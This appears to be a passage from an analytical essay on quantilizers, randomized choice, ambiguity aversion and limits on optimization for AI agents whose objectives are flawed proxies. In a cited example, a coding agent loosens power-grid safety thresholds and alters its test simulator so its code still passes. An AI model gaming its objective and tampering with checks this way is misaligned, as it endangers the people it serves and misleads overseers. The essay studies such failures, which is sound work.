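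Such an agent believes a lottery can be better than the outcomes it might produce. People take this view when they care about procedure, for example when two people toss a coin for something they can't divide. The usual reply is that winning a fair toss and winning through favouritism are different outcomes, and that expected utility can account for the preference once the outcome descriptions include this difference. The geometric average discussed earlier is a similar compromise, since using it meant choosing plan A 57% of the time to give each candidate utility function a share. But at most one of those candidates is V, and being fair to the others does not increase V.

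### Copies of an option

Softmax choice is KL-regularized choice with a uniform reference distribution. It gives two options with equal scores a probability of 1/2 each. If one of them is listed twice, with a trivial change such as a different colour of paint, its two versions together get 2/3 and the other option gets 1/3, although the agent's real choice is the same.

A quantilizer with a uniform reference distribution has the same fault. If 100 trivial variants of the loophole are added to the thousand plans, the top tenth consists of 110 plans, of which 101 are loopholes. The chance of drawing a loophole rises from 1% to 92%, and the average V falls from 6.92 to about −91. A search that tries small variations on the best plans it has found would add such variants to the list.

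The uniform distribution causes this problem, and a better distribution removes it. If the variants share the original loophole's 0.1% reference probability, both rules give the group the same total probability as before. A distribution based on how likely a person is to do something could have this property, provided that it covers courses of action and not descriptions of them. A maximizer doesn't need a carefully chosen distribution, because adding a second copy of the best option doesn't change the result.

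### Drawing again

Suppose a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 draws a plan that scores 8. If the agent still judges plans by U, it would give up as much as 0.02 points for a second draw, because that draw has a 1% chance of finding the loophole, which scores 2 points more. An agent that keeps the best-scoring of *n* draws takes the loophole with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Draws | Chance of the loophole | Average V |
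|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.92 |
| 10 | 9.6% | −2.3 |
| 100 | 63% | −60.5 |

With ten draws, the loophole is already about 96 times as likely as under the reference distribution, although the rule was supposed to limit that factor to ten.

The worst-case planner also wants to redraw after every draw. Redrawing guarantees almost 109 points more than a single plan that scores 8, so the planner would give up to that many points to do it. This doesn't make the loophole more likely, because the planner isn't keeping the highest score. But if each redraw takes 10 points, eleven redraws lose more points than hitting the loophole would.

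A planner can limit its losses by looking ahead. If it knows it will get exactly five offers, it can see that it will accept the fifth whatever it is holding. Accepting any of the first four therefore gains it nothing, so it pays only once. This reasoning works only if the planner knows which offer is last.

The planner could also stick to its first draw. Bade examines this option using Raiffa's suggestion of betting on black if a coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Suppose the agent slightly prefers a lottery with known odds to either bet. To stick to its plan after heads, the agent must now prefer the bet on black to that lottery, even though it has learned nothing about the urn. Bade proves that a strictly ambiguity-averse agent must either abandon some of its plans or let an unrelated coin flip change its preferences.

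Bade also proves that if an agent can randomize and always carries out its plan, its choices look exactly like those of some expected utility maximizer. This makes it harder to argue that soft choice is a real alternative to maximizing. The quantilizer's choices match those of the maximizer described earlier, which values each of the top hundred plans at 6.92 and breaks the tie at random.

Bade's own proposal is semi-consistency, under which the agent follows its plans when it gets real evidence but doesn't let a coin flip change its preferences. A semi-consistent agent randomizes only among options that are each optimal when taken alone. This is disastrous in the thousand-plan example, because the cautious agent takes the top plan, which is the loophole. Taken alone, that plan has a worst case of −100, slightly better than the −102 of a plan that scores 8.

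### What money pumps establish

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the trades in advance. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such cases to defend expected utility theory. The theory follows from four axioms:

- completeness, which requires the agent to be able to compare any two options;
- transitivity;
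- independence;
- continuity, which roughly means that no option is infinitely better than another.

Gustafsson claims to have compelling pumps against agents that violate any of them except continuity.

People who write about AI safety often go further and cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better whatever happens.) Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no such theorems exist. The famous results, such as Savage's, show only that an agent satisfies certain axioms if and only if we can represent it in this way. Money pumps do deal with dominated strategies, but *There are no coherence theorems* points out that they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. (One commenter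 tried to build a coherence theorem by adding pumps to an existing theorem from statistics. Thornley answered that the pump for transitivity rules out only cycles of preference, which is not enough.)

Completeness is the weakest point of the money-pump arguments. *Absolutist AI* (2023) notes that an agent with gaps in its preferences may follow a dominated strategy but doesn't have to, and that the money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has formalized a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The paper also cites Bales's argument that behaving like an expected utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and brings only limited benefits.

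These arguments help soft rules less than they might appear to. A maxmin agent's preferences are complete and transitive but violate independence, so the dispute over completeness doesn't help it. To avoid the money pump, it has to reject consequentialism, the assumption that an agent chooses at each step by looking only at what can still happen. Siniscalchi declined to treat that assumption as compulsory. An agent with incomplete preferences does avoid the pump, but its incompleteness only permits it to take any of the plans it can't compare. It may choose among them at random, but it gains nothing by doing so.

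Coherence is also a very weak requirement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximizing some utility function. A quantilizer does too, if the outcome includes whether it kept to the lottery. A critic of quantilizing must therefore also assume that V depends only on what the plans lead to. That assumption is plausible, but it is a claim about value that a money-pump argument cannot establish.

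### An opponent who knows the rule

The proof about mixtures assumes that an option's expected value doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to choose it. That assumption fails when someone can study the agent's rule and respond.

Take 100 plans that all score 8. Of these, 99 are worth 8 and one is secretly worth −100. If chance put the bad plan where it is, every plan has an expected value of 6.92, and it makes no difference whether the agent draws lots or always takes plan 1. Now suppose an opponent who knows the rule chooses which plan to spoil. The opponent picks the agent's most likely choice, so the expected value is

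$$8 - 108 \max_a \pi(a)$$

| Who placed the bad plan | Always take plan 1 | Draw uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.92 | 6.92 |
| An opponent who knows the rule | −100 | 6.92 |
| An opponent who also sees the draw | −100 | −100 |

The opponent doesn't have to guess very accurately. If it guesses a fixed choice correctly with probability *r*, that choice is worth 8 − 108*r*, which is below 6.92 when *r* exceeds 1%.

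Icard regards this kind of case as a trivial exception, because the agent's rule helps determine the state of the world. A maximizer that counts its rule among its options will also randomize, so the case doesn't distinguish soft agents from maximizers. Icard treats scientific trials that must convince a suspicious regulator similarly. The regulator can look for a flaw in any fixed assignment of patients, so a researcher may do better to assign them at random.

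It is less clear whether choosing at random is rational when an opponent has to guess the choice. In a penalty kick, the goalkeeper can anticipate any reason the kicker has for going right. If both choose left or right with equal probability, neither can gain by changing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Randomizing protects a player from being outguessed, but it also keeps the player from exploiting an opponent's habits. A kicker who thinks the goalkeeper is even slightly more likely to dive left should shoot right instead of randomizing. Icard describes an experiment by Rapoport and Budescu in which people played a competitive game for money. Most played quite unpredictably, but a few did as well or better with simple patterns.

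An agent that draws lots against an opponent has less trouble keeping to the result than the worst-case planner does. If the agent is equally likely to choose any of the 100 plans, the opponent has no reason to favour one when placing the bad plan. If the opponent is in fact equally likely to make any plan the bad one, plan 57 is still worth 6.92 after the agent has drawn it, so drawing again would gain nothing.

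The draw does have to be unpredictable. Programs usually compute their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. An opponent with a copy of the program and the seed can replay the draw, which puts the agent in the last row of the table.

### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa's coin offers a reason to randomize even without an opponent. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) use a version of it in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. One urn contains 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Another contains 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on white, which wins 49% of the time, to a bet on green or yellow, because they don't know the odds for those colours. But if you toss a fair coin and bet on green for heads and yellow for tails, you win with probability 50%, whichever colour is drawn from the second urn.

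Raiffa meant this as a criticism of people who avoid ambiguity. A defender of quantilizing can use it to argue for choosing at random, since a draw from the top hundred plans is the same kind of hedge.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three problems with Raiffa's argument. First, Ellsberg's subjects couldn't have used the coin because they didn't get to choose the colour in the comparisons that mattered, though this is no obstacle for an agent that can pick any plan. Second, the argument assumes that people will abide by the coin's result, which is the same problem of redrawing. Third, it assumes that the coin removes the uncertainty.

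Whether tossing a coin to choose between betting on green and betting on yellow removes the ambiguity depends on how you look at the bet. Whichever color ball is drawn, the coin gives you an even chance of having bet on it. But heads leaves you with a bet on green and tails with a bet on yellow, both at unknown odds. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, connects these two views to timing. Tossing the coin after the ball is drawn gives a complete hedge, while tossing it beforehand leaves you with an ambiguous bet. Anscombe and Aumann's framework, the standard one for this subject, includes an axiom that treats the two tosses as equivalent.

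Saito drops that axiom and lets people differ in how much they value randomizing. The agent gives weight δ to the worst case of the lottery as a whole, and weight 1 − δ to the average of the worst cases of its parts. At δ = 1 the agent agrees with Raiffa, and at δ = 0 the coin doesn't help. An agent who thinks the second urn could hold any mix of balls values the coin bet at 50δ%, and so prefers it to white only if δ is above 0.98.

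The quantilizer needs much less faith in its lottery. In the thousand-plan example, each plan's separate worst case is 110 points below its score. Write *e* for the average error and *M* for the largest ratio π(*a*)/*p*(*a*), as before. Saito's formula then gives a rule π the value

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \delta e M - (1-\delta)\cdot 110$$

The last term is the same for every rule, so doubts about the hedge have the same effect as reducing *e* to δ*e*. With *e* = 0.11, the agent still quantilizes with *q* = 0.1 if δ is above about 1.8%, and takes the top plan if δ is lower. Slight confidence in the hedge is enough because the single plans look so bad in the worst case.

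### Before or after the state is fixed

Other theorists have reached different conclusions about the coin, mostly because they model it differently. *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 1996) shows that an ambiguity-averse agent can strictly prefer to randomize in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, where the coin is part of the outcome. In a framework like Savage's, where the coin is part of the state of the world, the agent is indifferent to randomizing unless it prefers one randomizing device to another with the same probabilities.

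Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger prove in *Randomization and dynamic consistency* (2015) that a dynamically consistent agent is indifferent to tossing a coin beforehand, though it may strictly prefer some later tosses. This can be reconciled with Bade's account, in which a consistent agent follows the coin and benefits from it, if the two differ on whether the agent's plan may change its later preferences. Bade allows the plan to change them. If they must stay fixed, the agent can't consistently value the toss above the bets it leads to.

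An early toss might even do harm. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) gives the example of someone who can bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing but knows little about either city. A bet on Athens depends on one unknown, while tossing a coin to choose between the bets makes both cities relevant and still leaves the person with an ambiguous bet. In the paper's model, the person can narrow down the range of probabilities with some mental effort, and does this more effectively for one city than for two. The value of a lottery in this model is convex, so by Icard's general argument an early toss never helps. Similarly, a quantilizer that picks at random from a hundred plans makes the uncertainties of all hundred relevant, instead of those of just one.

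When an agent with a flawed proxy draws a plan at random, the loophole already exists. In that sense the draw comes late, which favours Raiffa's case for randomizing as a hedge. However, the agent usually won't find out where the loophole is before it has to act, so the plan it has drawn looks as ambiguous as it did before, and the agent will still want to draw again.

Experimental subjects don't agree about timing either. In a study by Dominiak and Schnedler that Saito discusses, 12 of the 14 people who were indifferent to a late toss were also indifferent to an early one. The 35 who liked a late toss were divided about an early one, and some disliked it.

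Kuzmics and colleagues offered the coin as an explicit option, with a third party tossing it after the experimenter had drawn the balls. Of 54 people, 26% took the coin and 37% bet on white. Other groups first watched videos. One video went through the coin bet ball by ball, and the other took each side of the coin in turn. Among those who saw both, 55% took the coin and 23% bet on white. When the coin wasn't on offer, seeing both videos raised betting on white from 45% to 58%. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people find ambiguity aversion appealing on reflection. The groups had only 44 to 60 people each, and the drop in bets on white from 37% to 23% falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Still, most people who had seen both videos chose the hedge when somebody else tossed the coin and carried out the result, which is the arrangement a quantilizer needs.

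### Agents that forget

Icard's most interesting case for randomizing involves neither an opponent nor ambiguity. The driver now faces 35 stop signs, with a 10% chance of a patrol officer at each. The driver loses 20 points for a ticket and a total of 1.1 to the power *K* points for *K* stops, because each stop wears out the car more than the last.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never stop | 70 |
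| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Stop 32 times and skip 3 signs | 27.1 |

A driver who remembers earlier signs should skip exactly three, and it doesn't matter which, but one who can't remember them has to follow the same rule at each sign. Without randomizing, the forgetful driver can only always stop or never stop, and flipping a coin at each sign does better than either.

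Memory can matter much more than this. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely, and an agent watches the tosses and keeps guessing which bias the coin has. The agent has only two mental states, one for each guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500, because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails. If the agent instead switches back to guessing 99% with a probability of about 3% each time it sees heads, it stays right at least 77% of the time.

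This is consistent with the proof about mixtures, because the forgetful driver makes a new draw at each sign. The coin can therefore produce behaviour that neither fixed rule can, such as skipping a few signs out of 35. The best policy is still the one with the highest expected utility among those the driver can carry out.

A flawed proxy creates this kind of problem only if the agent acts many times without coordinating. For example, 100 copies of a program that can't communicate might each have to choose one of the 100 plans from before, where the bad plan is equally likely to be any of them. If they all follow the same fixed rule, there is a 1% chance that every copy fails. If each chooses at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails and practically no chance that they all do. The average number of failures is one in both cases. Choosing at random is better if each additional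 failure lowers V by more than the last, and worse if a single failure is as bad as a hundred.

Icard also gives a more modest reason to randomize. If an agent has run out of time to think and the best option it has found is a lottery, it should take the lottery, even though more thought would normally turn up a fixed choice that is at least as good.

### Who puts the loophole there

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski bases the case for randomizing against adversaries on game theory, where mixed strategies are often useful. A mixed strategy is a random draw with fixed probabilities, and a quantilizer uses one. Demski thinks randomizing in this way stays more or less within Bayesian thought, but objects that simply averaging over utility functions doesn't explicitly deal with opponents. The example of the 100 plans supports the view that randomizing can be Bayesian, since the agent that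 draws lots there maximizes expected utility over rules.

Whether a proxy optimizer is in that position depends on where its errors come from. If a designer wrote a reward function with a mistake in it, the mistake stays the same when the agent changes its rule, so the agent is in the first row of the table, where lotteries make no difference. Searching for high scores may still make the top plans suspect, but the agent can deal with that by settling on one lower-scoring plan.

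A system that ranks products for sale is in a different position, because sellers study the ranking and design their listings to exploit it. If the system makes a fixed choice, sellers will try to make their own listing the one it picks. Drawing at random from the top tenth reduces what a seller can gain from a single fraudulent listing, but the seller can post a hundred of them. If the reference distribution counts listings, the fraudulent ones may fill the top tenth, just as the copies of the loophole did. So random choice works against opponents only if they can't see the draw or tamper with the reference distribution.

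An agent could also randomize over measures instead of plans. David Manheim, commenting on Demski's essay, argues that random choice and mixtures of several measures both help when people game the system. In public policy, they can make cheating harder than pursuing the real goal, though Manheim doubts that this fully applies to AI. Manheim expects both methods to help with causal errors too, where the agent has chosen a measure that is only correlated with the goal. For these errors, the two methods can probably fix the same mistakes, so an agent can average the measures instead of randomizing when nobody is gaming them.

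## Limits of computation as a reason for softness

Most of the arguments so far have let the agent think for as long as it likes. Real agents run out of time and memory, and people often give this as a reason for softness. But a limited agent could have any of three problems:

- It can't find the best option, because there are too many to check.
- It can't work out the right probabilities, so its estimates of expected V are off.
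- It ought to turn down the top option even when it has found it.

An agent optimizes mildly only when it turns down the option it ranks highest. An agent that checks ten plans and takes the best is maximizing over a short list, and an agent with rough probabilities can still take the option that scores highest on them. A defender of softness therefore has to show that weak search or rough estimates give the agent a reason to reject its top-ranked option.

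Weak search can protect an agent by accident. In the thousand-plan example, an agent that draws 13 plans from the reference distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy score gets an average V of about 5.6, because it rarely finds the loophole. With 1,000 draws, the average is about −60. The protection lasts only until the search improves, as with the weak systems that Taylor and colleagues described.

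### A standard of choice and a way of choosing

Nobody could maximize expected utility by brute calculation. Without some way to simplify, an agent with opinions about just 50 independent propositions would need a probability for each of 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which acts to choose, not how to arrive at them. A musician who tried to calculate the expected utility of every next note would probably ruin the performance. Habits, plans and rules of thumb may be efficient ways to maximize. The textbook also suggests that a liking for known odds, as in Ellsberg's urn, could save people the work of estimating unknown ones.

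Calculating uses resources. Suppose turning left is worth 8, turning right is worth 4, and working out which is better reduces the value of either by 0.5. An agent that already knows left is better should turn left without calculating, since calculating first would reduce the value to 7.5. An agent that has no idea which is better should calculate, since a blind guess has an expected value of only 6. The textbook's ideal agent never needs to calculate, because it is already certain of everything its evidence entails. It would know at once that the prime factors of 82,717 are 181 and 457. Real agents lack this certainty, so they have to decide how much calculation is worthwhile.

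### Deliberating about deliberation

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard for such agents, type II rationality, defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." It explains why an agent may sensibly stop thinking before it has found the best option. (Costs of processing information can also produce a KL penalty, separately from any adversary.)

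Deciding how to think also takes thought. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) discusses a chess program with a time limit for each move. To be type II rational, the program must examine the lines of play that lead to the best move it could find in time. Picking those lines may be harder than picking the move, and adding another level of deliberation to pick them raises the same problem again. Russell and Subramanian doubt that an agent could justify a less than ideal way of thinking by looking at a single decision.

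Their solution is to optimize the program instead of each decision. Let *M* be a machine and *L* the set of programs it can run. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L}\; \mathbb{E}[V \mid l \text{ runs on } M]$$

Every candidate program is by definition one the machine can run. The regress stops because finding the program is left to a designer or a learning process, not the agent. The best program need not contain a utility function or compare expected utilities.

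In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. An interruption will come at a uniformly random moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent must then act on the best answer it has. Running the slow procedure alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the quick one and then the middle one has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no program does better. So the best program never gets an answer from the slow procedure, though its answer is the best. On a machine four times as fast, the slow procedure alone has an expected value of about 0.58, and every program that matches this figure uses it.

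When interrupted, this agent takes the best answer it has reached, so it isn't soft. It also knows what each procedure is worth on average, which an agent with a flawed proxy doesn't know. If the machine can compute U but can't estimate the chance of a loophole, the best program may well reject the top-scoring plans. In the thousand-plan example, "take any plan that scores between 7 and 9" is a short program with a true value of 8. Bounded optimality can therefore recommend stopping short, but as a way to maximize expected V with little computation. It also ranks this program above a quantilizer, which gets 6.92. It would recommend a lottery only under some further limit, such as the poor memory of Icard's driver.

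### Weak optimizers as restricted maximizers

A mathematical result called the Crappy Optimizer Theorem makes it harder to draw a line between maximizing and doing something weaker. It concerns any process that takes a scoring function and returns an option, and it considers only the score of that option. The process has to meet four conditions:

- Adding a constant to every option's score adds the same constant to the score achieved.
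- Multiplying every score by a number that isn't negative multiplies the score achieved by that number.
- The score achieved on the sum of two functions is never more than the scores achieved on each separately, added together.
- If no option has a positive score, the process doesn't achieve one.

Any process that meets all four conditions does exactly as well as a maximizer choosing from some restricted set of lotteries over the options. One example is an agent that always examines the same ten plans. Another is a quantilizer, if we count its average score as the score achieved. The quantilizer's restricted set contains every lottery that gives no option more than 1/*q* times its reference probability.

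Other soft rules don't meet the theorem's conditions. A satisficer with a fixed threshold breaks the first, because adding a constant to every score can lift a poor option over the threshold. KL-regularized choice breaks the second. In the thousand-plan example with β = 1, doubling every proxy score raises the average from 7.58 to 8.70 on the original scale, although the doubled scores represent the same preferences. The theorem's author warned against treating it as the final word on optimization and advised readers to check which of its assumptions their favourite alternative to maximizing violates.

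Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't explain why the set of lotteries is limited in the way it is. The agent that examines ten plans is limited because it can't see the others, but the quantilizer has ranked every plan and still doesn't put all its probability on the top-ranked one. Its limit therefore needs a justification that the weaker agent's doesn't.

### The look-elsewhere correction

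Rough probabilities seem to give an agent a reason to optimize softly. Particle physicists who look for a signal in thousands of places expect to find some impressive flukes, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. Roger Dearnaley's *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* applies this idea to agents that compare many options. Such an agent's estimates may be wrong because it lacks the true hypothesis, started from a poor prior, or could only approximate Bayes' rule. The more options it compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it ranks highest, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

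Dearnaley would have the agent keep track of how uncertain each estimate is and subtract a multiple of that uncertainty before comparing options. The multiple depends on how many options are in competition. If all the options are equally good and their scores contain standard normal noise, the best of 10 scores about 1.5 standard deviations above its true value. The best of 100 scores about 2.5 too high, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes the general formula. For *N* options the figure never exceeds

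$$\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

and it gets close to this limit as *N* grows.

An agent therefore shouldn't distrust its winner in proportion to the number of options searched. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations. Dearnaley points out that even a rough count is useful for this reason, though the correction has to grow faster if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. The count should include only options close enough to the top for an error to make them win, and options that share the same errors count as fewer. (For 200,000 options the essay subtracts five standard deviations, slightly more than the 4.5 that normal errors would produce.)

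An agent that makes this correction is still a maximizer, because it always takes the option with the highest corrected estimate and needs neither a lottery nor a reference distribution. If every estimate is equally uncertain, the agent subtracts the same amount from each. The same option still ranks first, and the correction matters only for comparisons with something outside the search. Suppose a thousand plans are all worth 5, and the agent estimates them with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 8.2, so an agent that trusts it will turn down a guaranteed 6 and get 5. With the correction, the agent takes the 6. If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction also changes the order of the options, much as shrinkage did for the boxes of coins.

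The adjustment is also cruder than the Bayesian one. Let the thousand plans' true values be normally distributed around 0, with the same standard deviation of 1 as the noise. The best score will be about 4.6. Shrinkage halves it to 2.3, which is right on average, while subtracting 3.2 leaves only about 1.4. An agent that uses the cruder correction on all thousand plans would turn down the plan for a guaranteed 2 and lose about 0.3 on average. In the normal model, with τ as the standard deviation of the true values, σ as that of the noise, and κ as the average maximum of *N* standard normal draws, the winner's score exceeds its true value by

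$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}\,\kappa$$

on average. This follows from a result of Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, for the case of independent errors. It equals the full σκ only when the options are all equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) made a similar observation in a correction to their original paper: the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

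If the agent knows the prior and the noise, its estimate doesn't depend on the number of options. A plan that scores 4.6 has an expected value of 2.3 whether it beat nine rivals or 999. Knowing the number of options helps an agent that lacks a usable prior. Dearnaley accepts that a true Bayesian reasoner, which would need unlimited computing power, could do without error bars on its probabilities. Even for approximate reasoners, Dearnaley describes the effect of those error bars as second-order, and that effect disappears when the agent is only deciding whether to accept a single bet.

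None of this would stop an agent from choosing the loophole. The root-mean-square error in the thousand-plan example was about 3.48, so an agent that treated every plan as equally uncertain would subtract about 11 points from each and still choose the loophole. For plans unlike anything in the agent's evidence, Dearnaley recommends looking for new hypotheses that fit the evidence so far but predict trouble, and running a trial if possible. This is good advice, but a maximizer can follow it too.

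### Errors in training and the case for a limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from similar shortcomings to a "principled limit" on how far developers should optimize general-purpose AI. They question the common assumption that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. Three errors prevent this:

- Approximation error: the best solution lies outside what the model can represent.
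- Estimation error: the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet.
- Optimization error: training ends before it has found the best settings.

The model's shortfall is the sum of the three, none of which can be negative. Maier and colleagues accept that unlimited model size, perfect data and unlimited computation would remove all three. Misspecification would remain because developers would still be training on a proxy.

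Maier and colleagues then discuss mathematical work on what happens as selection by the proxy becomes more intense. If extreme values of V are more common than extreme gaps between U and V, more optimization keeps helping. As extreme gaps become relatively more common, more optimization becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, but Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default because a proxy for human preferences leaves so much unconstrained. Nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so they recommend stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent.

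Two of the three errors, optimization error and approximation error, don't support the recommended limit, because the limit increases them. Stopping early adds optimization error, and restricting the model adds approximation error. Estimation error and misspecification are better reasons for a limit, because they make the training objective differ from the one people intended. But that is the familiar argument about a flawed proxy, and it has little to do with computation.

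Not knowing where the turning point lies also doesn't settle where to stop. Suppose each optimization step adds 1 point of V, except that one of the first 100 steps, equally likely to be any of them, causes a loss of 50 and ends the process. After *x* safe steps, the next one is the bad one with probability 1/(100 − *x*). An expected utility maximizer continues while this is below 1/51, so it stops after 49 steps. If the loss were 1,000, it would never start. Both limits are principled by the critics' own standard, but they depend on the kind of probabilities and losses that Maier and colleagues say nobody knows. Without those numbers, the argument is a reason to worry about continuing, but a developer needs some other basis for deciding where to stop.

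### What faster computers change

An agent can spend extra computation on searching or on checking, and the two have opposite effects on the case for softness. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study a common method in which a language model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks one. They prove that an imperfect reward model can make the results worse once *N* passes a critical size. In one of their tests, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with *N* and then fell. The reward model's average squared error and how readily the language model produces good answers set a limit that no amount of sampling can overcome.

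They propose a rule with a χ² penalty, like the one used against reward hacking, and prove that it keeps its guarantee however large *N* becomes. The rule is optimal in their framework, which judges a method by the worst true reward function consistent with the reward model's error. Someone who rejects worst-case reasoning needn't accept that standard. Still, restraint becomes more valuable as the search grows while the proxy stays fixed.

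Checking has the opposite effect. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep a new version if it did better on a set of test questions. By the end, scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points higher than on fresh ones when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

Most rewrites after the first made things worse, which gives a maximizer a reason to be wary of apparent improvements. Let μ be the average true effect of a rewrite, *s* the standard deviation of those effects, and *e* that of the measurement noise. If the errors are independent, the rule that maximizes the expected gain from a single round is to accept the best rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds

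$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

With an average effect of −2 points, *s* = 2 and *e* = 4, the agent should demand a measured gain of 8 points. With sixteen times as many test questions, *e* falls to 1 and the agent should accept anything above half a point. Its reluctance is a response to noise, and it fades as the noise does. (In the experiments, a rule of this type did not beat simply accepting every apparent improvement over whole runs.)

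An agent can also try hardest to refute the options that look best, as one commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommended. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Whether the computational case for softness weakens as agents get faster depends on whether their checking keeps up with their search. It may not, because a faster agent can also consider more plans and stranger ones. But when the errors come from noise or inexact updating, the agent does best to correct its estimates and then maximize, and it needs less correction as it computes more. More computation helps much less with a missing hypothesis, and it doesn't help when people have specified the objective wrongly and the agent treats that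 objective as final.

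## Softness as a designer's choice, and what it presupposes

Designers who have specified an objective wrongly may suspect that they have, and they usually choose the agent's decision rule too. So a designer who accepts the whole case for maximizing expected utility can have a reason to build an agent that doesn't maximize.

### The 1% threshold

In the thousand-plan example, the top plan is a loophole worth −100. A maximizer whose model includes the loophole gets 8, and one whose model omits it gets −100. Suppose the designer can't tell which of these agents they have built and gives the omission a probability of ε. Maximizing is then worth

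$$8(1-\varepsilon) - 100\varepsilon = 8 - 108\varepsilon$$

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that ranks plans by the proxy U is worth 6.92 in either case. It does better once ε exceeds 1.08/108, or 1%.

The earlier threshold of 1.8% depended heavily on how bad the loophole was, but this one doesn't. Both agents get 8 unless they take the loophole. The quantilizer takes it one time in a hundred and the maximizer takes it with probability ε, so the designer only has to compare those two probabilities.

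The calculation assumes that the loophole exists. If the top plan is sound, a well-informed maximizer gets 10 and the quantilizer about 8. A designer who thinks a loophole is as likely as not should therefore quantilize only if ε is above 2.8%.

The designer can also have the quantilizer rank plans by the agent's best estimate of V instead of by U. If the agent's model includes the loophole, the top hundred plans are 99 worth 8 and one worth 4, which average 7.96. If the model omits the loophole, the average is still 6.92. If a loophole is certain to exist, this version beats maximizing once ε exceeds about 0.04%. Good modelling and softness can therefore be combined, and softness sacrifices very little value when the model is good.

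This is consistent with maximizing expected utility, because the designer applies that principle to the choice of a program, much as Russell and Subramanian recommend. The designer's reason for softness weakens as ε falls, and a designer nearly certain that the agent's model was complete would go back to a maximizer.

### Handing the doubt to the agent

A critic can reply that ε is just another probability, and that the designer should put it into the agent. The critic is right if the designer can express the doubt as the probability that a particular plan is a loophole. For example, an agent that gives the top plan a 5% chance of being a loophole takes a plan worth 8 instead, which is better than 6.92.

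But a designer's doubt is often much vaguer than that. A suspicion that the model left something out doesn't lower the score of any particular plan. The designer also has to write the objective before anyone knows what the agent will be able to do. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer sends a message about V, and the agent derives its proxy from that message and later learns about its environment. The designer therefore can't use the message to single out the dangerous outcomes within the agent's reach.

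Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the count, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. They accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

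"Never make a plan more than ten times as likely as people would" is a short message by comparison because records of what people do contain the rest of the information, so the designer doesn't have to put it into words.

An agent may also reason away a doubt that the designer has successfully passed on. Suppose it starts with the 5% chance of a loophole and runs 30 checks on the top plan, believing that each has a 10% chance of exposing any loophole. All 30 come back clean, so the agent lowers its probability to about 0.2% and takes the plan. If none of the checks can detect this kind of loophole, the probability should have stayed at 5%. A fixed limit on optimization would remain in force despite the clean results. If the checks were excellent, keeping the limit would waste about 2 points.

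The critic can again answer that the designer should have warned the agent about the checks. That answer works for any weakness the designer can describe, unless the designer distrusts the part of the agent that interprets such warnings. The argument for a built-in limit is hardest to dismiss in that case.

### Choosing how soft to be

The designer still has to choose *q*, and as Armstrong complained in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, a value that suits one possible world may be disastrous in another.

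Armstrong finds the strength of a pessimistic rule even harder to interpret. Suppose an AI system comes across an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. How reluctant it should be to press the button depends on whether the button starts or cancels a launch.

A designer who maximizes expected utility can choose *q* by averaging over the possible worlds. Suppose the thousand plans may contain 20 loopholes instead of one. Each loophole scores 10 and is worth −100, while 99 plans still score 8 and the rest score 4.

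| Rule | True value, one loophole | True value, 20 loopholes |
|---|---|---|
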